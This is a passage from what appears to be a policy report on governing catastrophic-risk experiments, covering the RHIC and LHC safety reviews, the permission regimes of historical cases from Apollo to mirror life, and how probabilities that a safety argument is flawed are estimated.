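The panel had calculated that RHIC would produce an average of one dangerous strangelet in ten years if the probability per collision were 5 × 10⁻¹², and it used this value as a benchmark. The limit from Dar and colleagues was roughly 10⁸ times lower, and the draft described it as "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". But at the benchmark value, RHIC would have had about a 63% chance of making at least one dangerous strangelet and destroying the Earth, so the panel had treated probable disaster as the borderline of safety. The limit in effect bounded the risk at one in 50 million, which the panel presented as a safety margin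 of a hundred million.

The same confusion led them to say that two of the weaker lunar bounds, one of which was about one in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At the limit they had calculated, RHIC would produce roughly one killer strangelet in that time.

In a note added to his paper in 2015, Kent guessed how the panel had gone wrong. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon would have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would have been about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were one in 10,000, the Moon would have produced about one dangerous strangelet on average, and would have had a 37% chance of producing none. Its survival is hardly evidence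 against a risk of that size.

After Kent's criticisms, the panel withdrew the reassuring descriptions, refined the calculation and added the concession about short-lived strangelets. It also put more weight on the theoretical arguments, which it still considered sufficient. Kent thought this an adequate scientific response, but objected that the argument for safety was no longer the one Brookhaven had presented to the public. He understood that the US government had authorized RHIC partly based on the first draft, and he knew of no attempt to seek authorization again. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

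### How black holes became possible

Nobody found a serious error in the panel's argument about black holes, but the theory it relied on soon had competitors.

On the standard view, gravity between particles becomes strong only at the Planck energy, about 10¹⁶ TeV (trillion electronvolts). Quarks at RHIC collide at about 0.2 TeV. Busza and colleagues acknowledged that later accelerators would reach higher energies, but called getting anywhere near the Planck energy "a pipe dream".

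Around the same time, other theorists proposed that space has extra dimensions, too small or too strongly curved for anyone to have noticed. Gravity would then grow much faster than usual at very short distances, and the true Planck energy might be as low as 1 TeV. RHIC would fall short of that by a factor of about five instead of nearly 10¹⁷. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was building, would collide protons at 14 TeV, which might be well above the true Planck energy. *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008) cites a prediction that the LHC could make up to one black hole per second.

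According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the physicists' assurances of 1999 turned out to be "substantially mistaken". That is true of their reasoning about future colliders, but not of their conclusion about RHIC, which held even under the new theories. Still, people deciding about the LHC could no longer rely on a safety argument with a margin of many orders of magnitude, because new theories had invalidated it within a few years, without any experiment.

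CERN's own panel reviewed the LHC and reported in 2003 that there was no basis for any conceivable threat. For black holes, the panel relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that they give off radiation and shrink. Any black hole produced at the LHC would be so small that it should vanish almost instantly. Most physicists accept the theory, but nobody had observed the radiation, and a few theorists had asked whether it always occurs. *Black Holes at the LHC* (2008) describes black holes at the collider as the first chance to check whether physicists understand Hawking radiation correctly. An experiment's safety should not depend on a theory that the experiment would be the first to test, unless there are other grounds for thinking the experiment is safe.

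### An argument that did not need evaporation

CERN commissioned a new review before the LHC started. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) began by comparing the LHC's collisions with those of cosmic rays. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors would see about 10¹⁷ proton collisions. Cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, which amounts to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The figure for the visible universe is about 10³¹ programmes. This comparison adequately addresses the concern about vacuum decay, since a bubble would expand no matter how fast the particles around it were moving, but not the concern about black holes, which raise the same problem of speed as strangelets on the Moon.

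In a separate study, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) examined in detail what would follow if the usual reassurances were false. They first explained why a black hole should decay even if Hawking's calculation is flawed. Quantum mechanics allows a heavy object to decay unless a conservation law prevents it. No such law protects a black hole made from quarks, so it should turn back into ordinary particles in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds. They then assumed that the black hole would not decay and studied the consequences.

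A stable black hole would usually start with an electric charge, because the quarks that formed it are charged. Matter slows charged particles in a well-understood way. The Earth would stop charged black holes with a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. If such objects were dangerous, the Earth and the Sun would not have lasted billions of years.

This conclusion fails only if a black hole loses its charge quickly and yet does not evaporate. Physicists expect closely related quantum effects to cause both charge loss and evaporation, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which one happens without the other, but they allowed for the possibility anyway. A fast neutral black hole would pass straight through the Earth, and probably the Sun, while a slow one from the LHC might stay inside the Earth. The survival of the Earth and Sun therefore would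 not show that the LHC was safe.

The danger from a trapped black hole then depends on how fast it grows, which depends on how far the extra-strong gravity reaches. If it reaches less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the black hole would grow too slowly to do noticeable damage before the Sun dies. If it reaches further, the black hole could damage the Earth sooner. For those cases, Giddings and Mangano studied white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack about the mass of the Sun into the volume of the Earth. A white dwarf is dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole, which would then grow about 19,000 times faster than it would inside the Earth. They found that white dwarfs could not have survived to their known ages if the strong gravity reached beyond about 15 ångströms. Because 15 is less than 200, any black hole that could grow fast enough to threaten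 the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

Giddings and Mangano also chose assumptions that made safety harder to establish. They assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. They assumed that cosmic rays were mostly heavy nuclei, which make fewer black holes than protons of the same energy, although the evidence was beginning to favour protons. They used only white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields, since a strong field would reduce the energy of cosmic rays before they hit, and they listed eight suitable stars, some more than a billion years old. Neutron stars are denser still, but have stronger fields. Neutrinos would avoid this problem because magnetic fields do not affect them, but nobody had yet measured enough of them at these energies, and Giddings and Mangano did not treat the bound based on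 them as certain.

To assess the risk from strangelets, Ellis and colleagues could use data from RHIC that the 1999 panel did not have. Particles emerged from RHIC's collisions as if from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet's parts must be cold enough to stick together, so the group compared making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same furnace model described the results for copper and gold. This supports the panel's use of iron as a substitute for gold, which Kent had questioned, but only indirectly, because RHIC measured ordinary particles, not strangelets.

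CERN then asked its Scientific Policy Committee, a group of outside scientists who advise its governing council, to check the report. The committee endorsed the conclusions in 2008.

### Plaga's objection

The white-dwarf argument assumes that anything dangerous to the Earth would also be dangerous to a white dwarf. In August 2008 the physicist Rainer Plaga proposed an exception. He used a model in which small black holes radiate much less than Hawking predicted, but more as they grow. In his example, a black hole inside the Earth would grow to about a kilogram in a few thousandths of a second. Its radiation would then be intense enough to push away incoming matter and stop its growth. It would go on radiating about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb exploding every second.

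That would be catastrophic for the Earth. A similar black hole inside a white dwarf would give off more power, but only about one ten-thousandth of what the star already loses as it cools, so astronomers would see nothing unusual. If Plaga was right, the survival of white dwarfs was no evidence against this danger.

*Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) replied within weeks that Plaga had misused a formula. The power that a black hole radiates depends on its radius. He had calculated the power from the mass, using a relation between mass and radius that holds in ordinary space but fails with the extra dimensions his example needed. With the correct radius, the standard formula gives about a ten-millionth of a watt, so his figure was too high by a factor of 10²³. That figure also contradicted his own premise that these black holes radiate less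 than the standard theory predicts.

The criticism seems to dispose of Plaga's example, though he disputed it in an appendix to his paper. He also raised an objection that the short reply did not discuss. Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes of at least three times the new Planck mass, because theory becomes unreliable below that. Plaga pointed out that lighter ones might still form, and that nobody could be sure a white dwarf would stop them. He did not show that they would be dangerous, and to be dangerous they would also have to be stable and neutral, which few physicists think possible. But on this point the supposedly independent check still depended on theory.

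An accident unrelated to these safety concerns delayed the LHC's first collisions until late 2009. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that a faulty electrical connection caused a large helium leak during testing. Repairs took more than a year. Neither collider has produced any of the feared objects.

### What the reviews did well and what they left out

The collider reviewers worked more openly than the Trinity physicists. They published their assumptions and calculations, so outsiders such as Kent could find mistakes and the panel could correct them. The 2008 study went further than its predecessors by examining whether the LHC would still be safe if a widely accepted theory were wrong. Ellis and colleagues also planned a check after the collider started. They expected the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions to provide an initial test of the furnace model on which their strangelet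 argument depended.

But neither review specified how much risk would be too much. In their revised report, Busza and colleagues wrote, "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". Ellis and colleagues gave neither a limit nor an overall probability. We therefore cannot say what result would have stopped either machine. Kent was arguing against an unwritten standard when he said that the limit should be far stricter than the bounds from the Moon and the stars.

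The panel also defined its bounds loosely, without stating a confidence level. The lunar figures correspond to a risk at which the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. At the usual 95% confidence level, each bound would be about three times weaker, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

The reviewers of 1999 also did not say how long their conclusions would hold. Dar and colleagues did warn that their method would give a margin about 53,000 times smaller for heavy-ion collisions at the LHC, which would bound the risk only at about one in a thousand over ten years. They recommended finding better limits or relying more on theory, and the 2008 review mostly relied on theory. New machines also reopen the black-hole question. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, again used white dwarfs and neutron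 stars to analyse a proposed 100 TeV collider, with about seven times the LHC's collision energy.

Finally, nobody was assigned to challenge the safety case. Kent recommended having one team make the case and another look for flaws in it. At Brookhaven and CERN, the search for flaws was left to volunteers, and the reviewers could choose which objections to answer. John Ellis told *Physics World* in 2010 that there had been no scientific motivation for the LHC safety reviews, and called their result a "foregone conclusion".

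## Case record: experiments that needed outside permission

The laboratories at Brookhaven and CERN commissioned their own safety reviews and then went ahead. Other experimenters have had to ask permission first from a president, a committee of government departments, a funding agency or a group of treaty states. Few of these experiments threatened everyone on Earth, but someone outside the project could delay or reject most of them.

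### Experiments that must go to the President

The closest thing to a general rule for launch decisions is National Security Action Memorandum 235, which President Kennedy signed in April 1963. The memorandum, *Large-Scale Scientific or Technological Experiments with Possible Adverse Environmental Effects* (White House, 1963), covers any large experiment by a federal agency that might have "significant or protracted effects on the physical or biological environment". It also covers experiments that people at home or abroad might allege have such effects, even if the agency is sure the allegation is false.

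The agency must tell the President's science adviser about the experiment early enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel it, and must submit a detailed evaluation of its importance and possible effects. The adviser checks whether the agency has weighed the need against the danger, and can demand more studies or carry out his own. An experiment that may do significant or lasting harm needs the President's approval to go ahead.

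The Trinity physicists had no rule like this one, which specifies who decides and requires a review before the point of no return. But the rule sets no limit on acceptable risk, and it makes a large exception for experiments with major national security implications, such as atmospheric nuclear tests. The national security adviser chooses the review procedure for those case by case. The public learns about an experiment only after the President has approved it.

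In December 1977 President Carter replaced the memorandum with Presidential Directive 25. The directive kept most of the procedure but limited the requirement for presidential approval to experiments that might have "particularly serious or protracted adverse effects". The head of the agency proposing the experiment could approve other experiments. *Launch Approval Processes for the Space Nuclear Power and Propulsion Enterprise* (Buenconsejo, Lal and colleagues, 2019) reprints the directive in full.

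The directive's wording seems to have covered the RHIC collider, because the Department of Energy paid for it and a newspaper had suggested that it could destroy the Earth. But the directive relies on the agency that wants the experiment to notify the White House, and it is not clear that the department ever did. The directive also binds only federal agencies, so a company spending its own money would not have to notify the White House.

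In August 2019, the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019) replaced the directive's ninth paragraph, on nuclear-powered spacecraft, but left the paragraphs on experiments in force. Directives of this kind normally last until a president withdraws them, so the rule probably still applies. No president is known to have used it to refuse an experiment. Agencies may have dropped doubtful proposals early, or they may rarely have submitted any.

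### Nuclear-powered spacecraft

The record for the ninth paragraph is much fuller. Spacecraft that travel far from the Sun often run on the heat of decaying plutonium, and a failed launch can scatter it. In 1964 a US Navy satellite failed to reach orbit and burned up with nearly a kilogram of plutonium on board. Engineers then redesigned plutonium generators to survive a fall through the atmosphere.

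Under the 1977 directive, the President or the White House science office had to approve any launch with more than a small amount of radioactive material. A heater containing two grams of plutonium fuel was enough to trigger the full procedure. NASA wrote an environmental study, the Department of Energy wrote a safety analysis, and a panel from several agencies reviewed that analysis. The process took more than six years on average and cost about $40 million per mission.

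Buenconsejo and colleagues found that the White House had never refused a launch. Officials who had worked on approvals for two missions told them that the final review took less than a week and that everyone knew the result in advance. The decision came no more than three months before launch. By then NASA had a finished spacecraft, and missing the launch window could have meant standing down the whole mission.

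The panel had more influence than the White House, although it could only advise. NASA and the Department of Energy treated its questions as orders. After a rocket exploded in 1997 and dropped burning solid fuel on its launch site, the reviewers realized they had no data on how a plutonium generator would behave near such a fire, and the agencies ran new tests. The panel's comments on the Cassini mission to Saturn led the Department of Energy to improve the modules that hold the plutonium. The panel was only partly independent. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, noted that some members had direct interests in developing or using the systems under review.

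Nobody had told the panel how safe a launch had to be, so the analysis tended to continue until time or money ran out. The 2019 memorandum set a numerical standard under which the chance of an accident that exposes any member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation should not exceed 1 in 100,000. That dose is about 80 times what an average American receives from natural sources in a year, based on the figure in *White House Overhauls Launch Approval Process for Nuclear Spacecraft* (Ambrose, 2019).

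Under the same memorandum, most launches no longer need the President's authorization. A government launch needs it only if the chance of such an accident is at least one in a million, or if the spacecraft carries a reactor with highly enriched fuel. The head of the agency flying the mission authorizes the rest. The White House (2026) has since told agencies to look for efficiencies in safety analysis and launch approval so that new space reactors can meet their target dates, the first of which is in 2030. Some of the old analysis was repetitive, but Kennedy's rule had required notice early enough to cancel a project, and a review that has to fit a launch date can hardly allow for such notice.

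### The Apollo quarantine

In 1960 a board of the National Academy of Sciences warned that spacecraft might bring back microbes from the Moon. Two years later, according to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001), the astronomer Carl Sagan raised the remote possibility that such microbes could destroy life on Earth. Most scientists thought that life on the Moon was very unlikely, but nobody could test a sample before the astronauts returned with one.

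Other government departments had some leverage over NASA because they were responsible for keeping foreign diseases and pests out of the country. According to a National Academies chronology, a July 1965 meeting between NASA and the Public Health Service recommended that NASA get its laboratory for lunar samples only if it accepted responsibility for keeping astronauts and materials behind biological barriers. The following year an Interagency Committee on Back Contamination began work, with members from the health, agriculture and interior departments, the National Academy of Sciences and NASA itself. The committee reviewed the containment plan, and NASA sought its approval before releasing the astronauts and their rocks. This gave the committee something close to a veto over ending the quarantine. It never tried to stop the mission from leaving, and it is much less clear whether it could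 have.

The Apollo 11 quarantine failed at its most important point, the recovery at sea. The safest plan for containment was to lift the sealed capsule onto the recovery ship with the crew inside. NASA considered this too risky for the astronauts, so in July 1969 a swimmer opened the hatch at sea and passed in isolation suits. According to IFLScience, the capsule had already vented air as it came down. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, said "we would have been toast" if the Moon had harboured organisms able to reproduce in the ocean.

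Once ashore, the crew finished a quarantine of about three weeks in the new laboratory. NASA had spent well over $100 million on these precautions. In 2023 Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, published a study showing that the laboratory leaked too. According to Fast Company Middle East, some of its sterilizing equipment was cracked or melting, and NASA hid such problems from the public. CTV News quotes Degroot's conclusion that any lunar microbes "would likely have escaped".

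The committee that accepted the open hatch was not necessarily careless. Its members had to weigh a probable danger to three astronauts against a very improbable danger to everyone, and the first can easily outweigh the second. But they chose after NASA had designed the capsule and while it was racing to meet Kennedy's deadline of a landing before 1970. Sealing the vents or changing the recovery would have taken time. NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14 in 1971, when the samples had shown no sign of life.

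### Biology: from Asilomar to mirror life

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. It had no authority to enforce the pause, but scientists generally kept to it.

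The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, and that a few experiments should wait. They had little data, so the estimates were mostly the judgement of experts, many of whom wanted to do the experiments.

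The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into rules in June 1976. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee reviewed the riskier proposals, and the rules prohibited some experiments. The NIH could enforce the rules because a university that broke them might lose its grants. Companies were free to ignore them, though many complied. The NIH relaxed the rules in stages as research continued without the feared accidents.

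The biologists at Asilomar, which is often cited as a model for AI, had an advantage that people deciding on a launch lack. They could begin with weakened organisms in sealed rooms and learn something about the next step from each uneventful year. They also believed, correctly, that most of the danger lay in particular experiments, which a committee could postpone while the rest of the field carried on.

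The rules did not settle how to handle research that deliberately makes a dangerous pathogen more dangerous. In 2011 two teams altered a bird flu virus so it could spread between mammals. The US government's biosecurity advisers examined the work only when the papers were ready for publication, too late to prevent the experiments. In October 2014 the government stopped funding research that might make the viruses behind influenza, SARS and MERS more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review before funding. Officials asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The review covered only a handful of projects in its first years, partly because the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it for review.

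A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and told agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous research of this type in the meantime. The NIH halted dozens of projects that summer. The September deadline passed without a new policy, so for a time the government was refusing work without having settled its criteria. The refusal still took effect, and quickly, because the government controlled the money. It had much less control over privately funded work, for which the order requested a separate plan.

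Mirror life is the one case in which scientists tried to prevent an experiment long before anyone could carry it out. The molecules of living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same arrangement. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such an organism and natural predators might not be able to eat it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Some of them had worked towards making mirror cells.

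They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning, and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that they would not be dangerous. They also asked funders not to support the work. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, whereas Kent had to find flaws in the case for a collider that was almost ready. It also helps that the signatories thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so no laboratory had a finished project to lose. But the recommendation depends on scientists and funders agreeing with it, and no official body can enforce it worldwide.

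### Lake Vostok and LOHAFEX

When an experiment takes place somewhere no state owns, the experimenter's own government may be the only one able to stop it. Two such experiments went through procedures written for their particular setting, which are separate from general treaty duties to consult other states.

Lake Vostok lies under almost four kilometres of Antarctic ice, which has cut it off from the surface for millions of years. Russian-led drillers stopped about 130 metres above it in 1998, with a borehole full of kerosene and other fluids that could have polluted the lake. The danger was local, but nobody could have undone the pollution.

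Under the environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, a state planning an activity likely to have more than a minor or transitory impact must write a Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation. It circulates a draft to the other treaty states, whose environmental committee discusses it. The state must respond to their comments, but it makes the final decision itself. Their review can delay that decision for no more than 15 months from the date the draft is circulated.

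In 2003 the committee found gaps in Russia's draft, including in its treatment of the drilling fluid. Russia revised its plan and filed a final evaluation in 2010. Its drillers broke through to the lake on 5 February 2012, at the end of the short Antarctic season. They had kept the pressure in the borehole low so that lake water would rise into it and freeze, keeping the fluid out of the lake. The water rose but mixed with the fluid, and scientists later disagreed about whether traces of bacteria in the samples came from the lake or the drill. The other states had obtained years of delay and a more careful plan, but they had no power to block the drilling.

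LOHAFEX was a German and Indian experiment to fertilize a patch of the Southern Ocean with iron. Iron makes plankton grow, and the scientists wanted to know how much of the carbon that plankton absorbs would sink. In May 2008 the states in the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow ocean fertilization until the science was better. They made an exception for small studies in coastal waters, but LOHAFEX would cover about 300 square kilometres of open sea. That October the states that regulate dumping at sea accepted legitimate research if each proposal was assessed first. Neither decision was legally binding.

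The research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town in January 2009 to run an experiment that would add iron to the ocean. Environmental groups protested, and Germany's environment ministry wanted the experiment stopped. The research ministry, which funded the institute running it, ordered the scientists to wait while outside institutes reviewed the plan. The reviewers found no serious environmental objection, and the ministry let the experiment begin about two weeks later. The iron produced a modest bloom of algae, but small animals ate much of it, and little carbon sank.

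That pause shows that a ministry controlling the money can stop a ship even after it has sailed. It also shows how little the treaty states could do, because although they had set the standard, Germany decided what it meant and whether its own expedition met it.

### Who could make a refusal stick

The most effective refusals came from officials who controlled something the experimenters needed and had no stake in the result. An unlikely example is the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which in July 1976 stopped riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for several months, even though the experiments could meet the new federal rules. A panel of residents with no expertise in the field heard from both sides, and the city then allowed the work under somewhat stricter conditions.

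In 2024 the city of Alameda, California, shut down a test of equipment for spraying sea salt, which researchers hope could brighten clouds and cool the Earth. The University of Washington had planned to run the test for months, but it lasted about 20 minutes, according to E&E News' *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show*. City consultants later found no significant health risk, but the council still refused to let the test resume. The council had real power to refuse, though it may not have used it well, and it could not have stopped the same work from moving elsewhere.

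National governments had wider authority but usually had more to lose by refusing permission. The White House wanted its spacecraft to fly, NASA wanted to reach the Moon on time, and Russia wanted to be the first to reach the lake. In all three cases, outside reviewers got the plan changed more easily than they could have gotten it cancelled.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Evidence required | Outcome |
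|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large federal experiments, since 1963 | Possible major or lasting effects, or allegations of them | President; since 1977, agency heads for less serious cases | Evaluation of importance and effects | No known refusal |
| Nuclear-powered spacecraft, 1977–2019 | More than a small amount of radioactive material | President or White House science office | Environmental study, safety analysis and panel review | No refusals; some safer designs |
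| Apollo quarantine, 1969–71 | Return of people and material from the Moon | NASA, with an interagency committee | Containment plan; tests on samples and crew | Launch on schedule; leaky containment |
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Experiments judged hazardous | Scientists at first, then the NIH | Expert estimates of risk, matched to precautions | Pause, bans on some work, gradual relaxation |
| Enhanced pathogens, from 2014 | Research that could make certain pathogens more dangerous | US funding agencies and the White House | From 2017, comparison of risks, benefits and alternatives | Funding pauses in 2014 and 2025 |
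| Mirror life, from 2024 | Any attempt to create mirror bacteria | No official body; scientists and funders | Compelling evidence that it would be safe | Voluntary call not to proceed |
| Lake Vostok, 2003–12 | More than a minor or transitory impact | Russia, after comments from treaty states | Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation | Delay and a revised plan, then entry |
| LOHAFEX, 2009 | Ocean fertilization outside coastal waters | German research ministry | Outside reviews of the plan | Two-week pause, then approval |

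## Formal analysis: the chance that the safety argument is wrong

An official who can refuse an experiment still has to judge how dangerous it is, often with little to go on except experts' estimate of the probability of disaster. Ord and colleagues argue that people misread such estimates. The experts' figure is the chance of disaster if their safety argument is sound, but the official needs the overall chance, which includes the possibility that the argument is wrong. When the experts' figure is very small, the overall chance can be a thousand times larger.

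### From one in a billion to one in a million

Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

P(X) is the overall probability of disaster. P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(¬A), the probability that it is flawed, is 1 − P(A). P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|¬A) is the probability if it is flawed. The number in the experts' report is P(X|A). A report normally gives only this number, because no argument can fully allow for its own failure.

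Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that a catastrophe would be very unlikely even if it were flawed, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million. Nearly all of this comes from the second half of the sum. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a flaw in the argument, not an extraordinary piece of bad luck.

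Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Disaster if argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Disaster if argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Experts call disaster impossible | 0 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.000 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Flaw ten times likelier | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Flaw a thousand times less likely | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
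| Disaster after a flaw a hundred times likelier | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Disaster after a flaw a thousand times less likely | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

Even if the experts improved their calculation until it gave a probability of zero, the overall risk would hardly change. The chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster after a flaw have equal weight in the formula, but there is much less evidence about the second. Records of past mistakes give some idea of how often arguments are flawed, while the chance of disaster after a flaw could be anywhere from close to zero to close to one. In practice, the result therefore depends mostly on the value chosen for that chance.

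The correction is large only when the experts' figure is tiny. If they had said 10%, a small chance of error would barely change it. A flaw could also mean that the experts had overstated the danger, but when their figure is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher.

Safety engineers have arrived at a similar structure. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), confidence in a claim depends on confidence in the evidence and on two judgements about the claim, one if the evidence holds and one if it fails. Anyone who uses the method has to write down the second judgement, which the collider reviewers never did.

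### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts routinely deal with parameter uncertainty, where they know which quantities matter but not their exact values. An astronomer who is unsure of an asteroid's speed can repeat the calculation for a range of speeds and include that uncertainty in the published probability. But varying the speed won't reveal that the astronomer forgot the pull of another planet or misplaced a minus sign.

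To cover such mistakes, Ord and colleagues divide the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Here T means that the theories are adequate, M that the model built from them is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for most asteroids, though not for electrons in atoms. Because the formula multiplies the three probabilities, an argument that is 99% reliable at each stage is about 97% reliable overall.

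Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a failed theory. In the nineteenth century he calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. He had not allowed for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. A physicist who left it out today would be making a modelling mistake, so whether an error counts as one of theory or of modelling depends partly on what people know at the time.

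A flaw in a model can be mundane. *Not Normal* (Bailey 2016) describes one at LEP, the collider that CERN ran before the LHC. For five years, physicists measuring the mass of a particle called the Z boson did not know that local trains were affecting their results, so their list of possible errors did not include trains. Current leaked from the electric railway, flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and altered its magnetic field.

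Calculations can contain simple errors. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Long arguments leave more room for such errors. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument by Dar and colleagues that strangelets from the RHIC collider would not destroy the Earth. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, yet it was meant to show that the risk was at most two in a billion per year.

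### How often experts are wrong

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw partly from retractions, the papers that journals formally withdraw. A 2007 study of biomedical journals found about six retractions per 100,000 papers. It estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. But it may be lower for a report on whether a machine could destroy the Earth, because more than a third of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for misconduct, physics may be more reliable than biomedicine, and few ordinary papers get as much attention as such a report. One in a thousand is a reasonable but rough guess at the chance of a flaw in an ordinary argument that looks sound.

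Small slips are much more common. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the right dose. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues infer that a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable. At that rate, the 30-step strangelet argument would have about a 3% chance of containing an error.

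The two RHIC reviews of 1999 are a more relevant sample, though a tiny one. Both contained errors, so some kind of error seems normal in such reviews, but none of these errors reversed a conclusion.

The formula works only if "flawed" means the same thing in both the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw. If it includes every slip, the chance of a flaw is high, but the chance of disaster given a flaw is lower because most slips are harmless. If it includes only mistakes that undermine the conclusion, flaws are rarer but more dangerous. Combining the error rate for all slips with the danger from mistakes that undermine the conclusion would greatly exaggerate the risk.

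#### Error bars in physics

Physicists usually publish an error bar with each measurement, and later measurements show whether it was wide enough. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) gives the example of Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was wrong by three standard deviations because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

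The two researchers also measured how common such surprises were by counting how often a new result fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, 1999). If the error bars were right, this would happen 2% of the time. The blog Overcoming Bias reports that it happened for 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

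Bailey's much larger study covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If errors followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five standard deviations about six times in ten million. In particle physics they did so 2.4% of the time. For seven fundamental constants, including the speed of light, the rate was 7.8%, more than 100,000 times what a bell curve predicts. Six leading national laboratories did far better when they measured physical standards such as length and mass, so careful work can reduce the problem.

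These records are a good reason to distrust any tiny probability calculated by extending a bell curve far beyond the data. They are weaker evidence about whether a safety argument will fail, because a measured constant can be many standard deviations from the true value and still be nearly right. Millikan's result was off by only 0.6%. An error of that size would not have mattered even in the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere, where the worst-case safety factor was 1.6.

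Predictions about society tend to be worse than measurements in physics. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give a formula for the chance that the truth lies more than two stated standard deviations away. That chance is 5% on the bell curve, but when the formula is fitted to past errors, it is about 25% for physical measurements and almost 50% for projections of population and energy use. *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) had earlier proposed using such records to widen the error bars in risk assessments. For self-improving AI, the energy projections may be the better guide, because a reviewer would have to predict how a new technology will develop and how people will use it.

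Experts are well calibrated when events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are the standard example. They make many similar predictions and soon learn whether each was right, an advantage that national security officials rarely have. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by these officials and found them overwhelmingly overconfident. People who review launches have even less chance to learn, because they see so few cases.

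#### Castle Bravo

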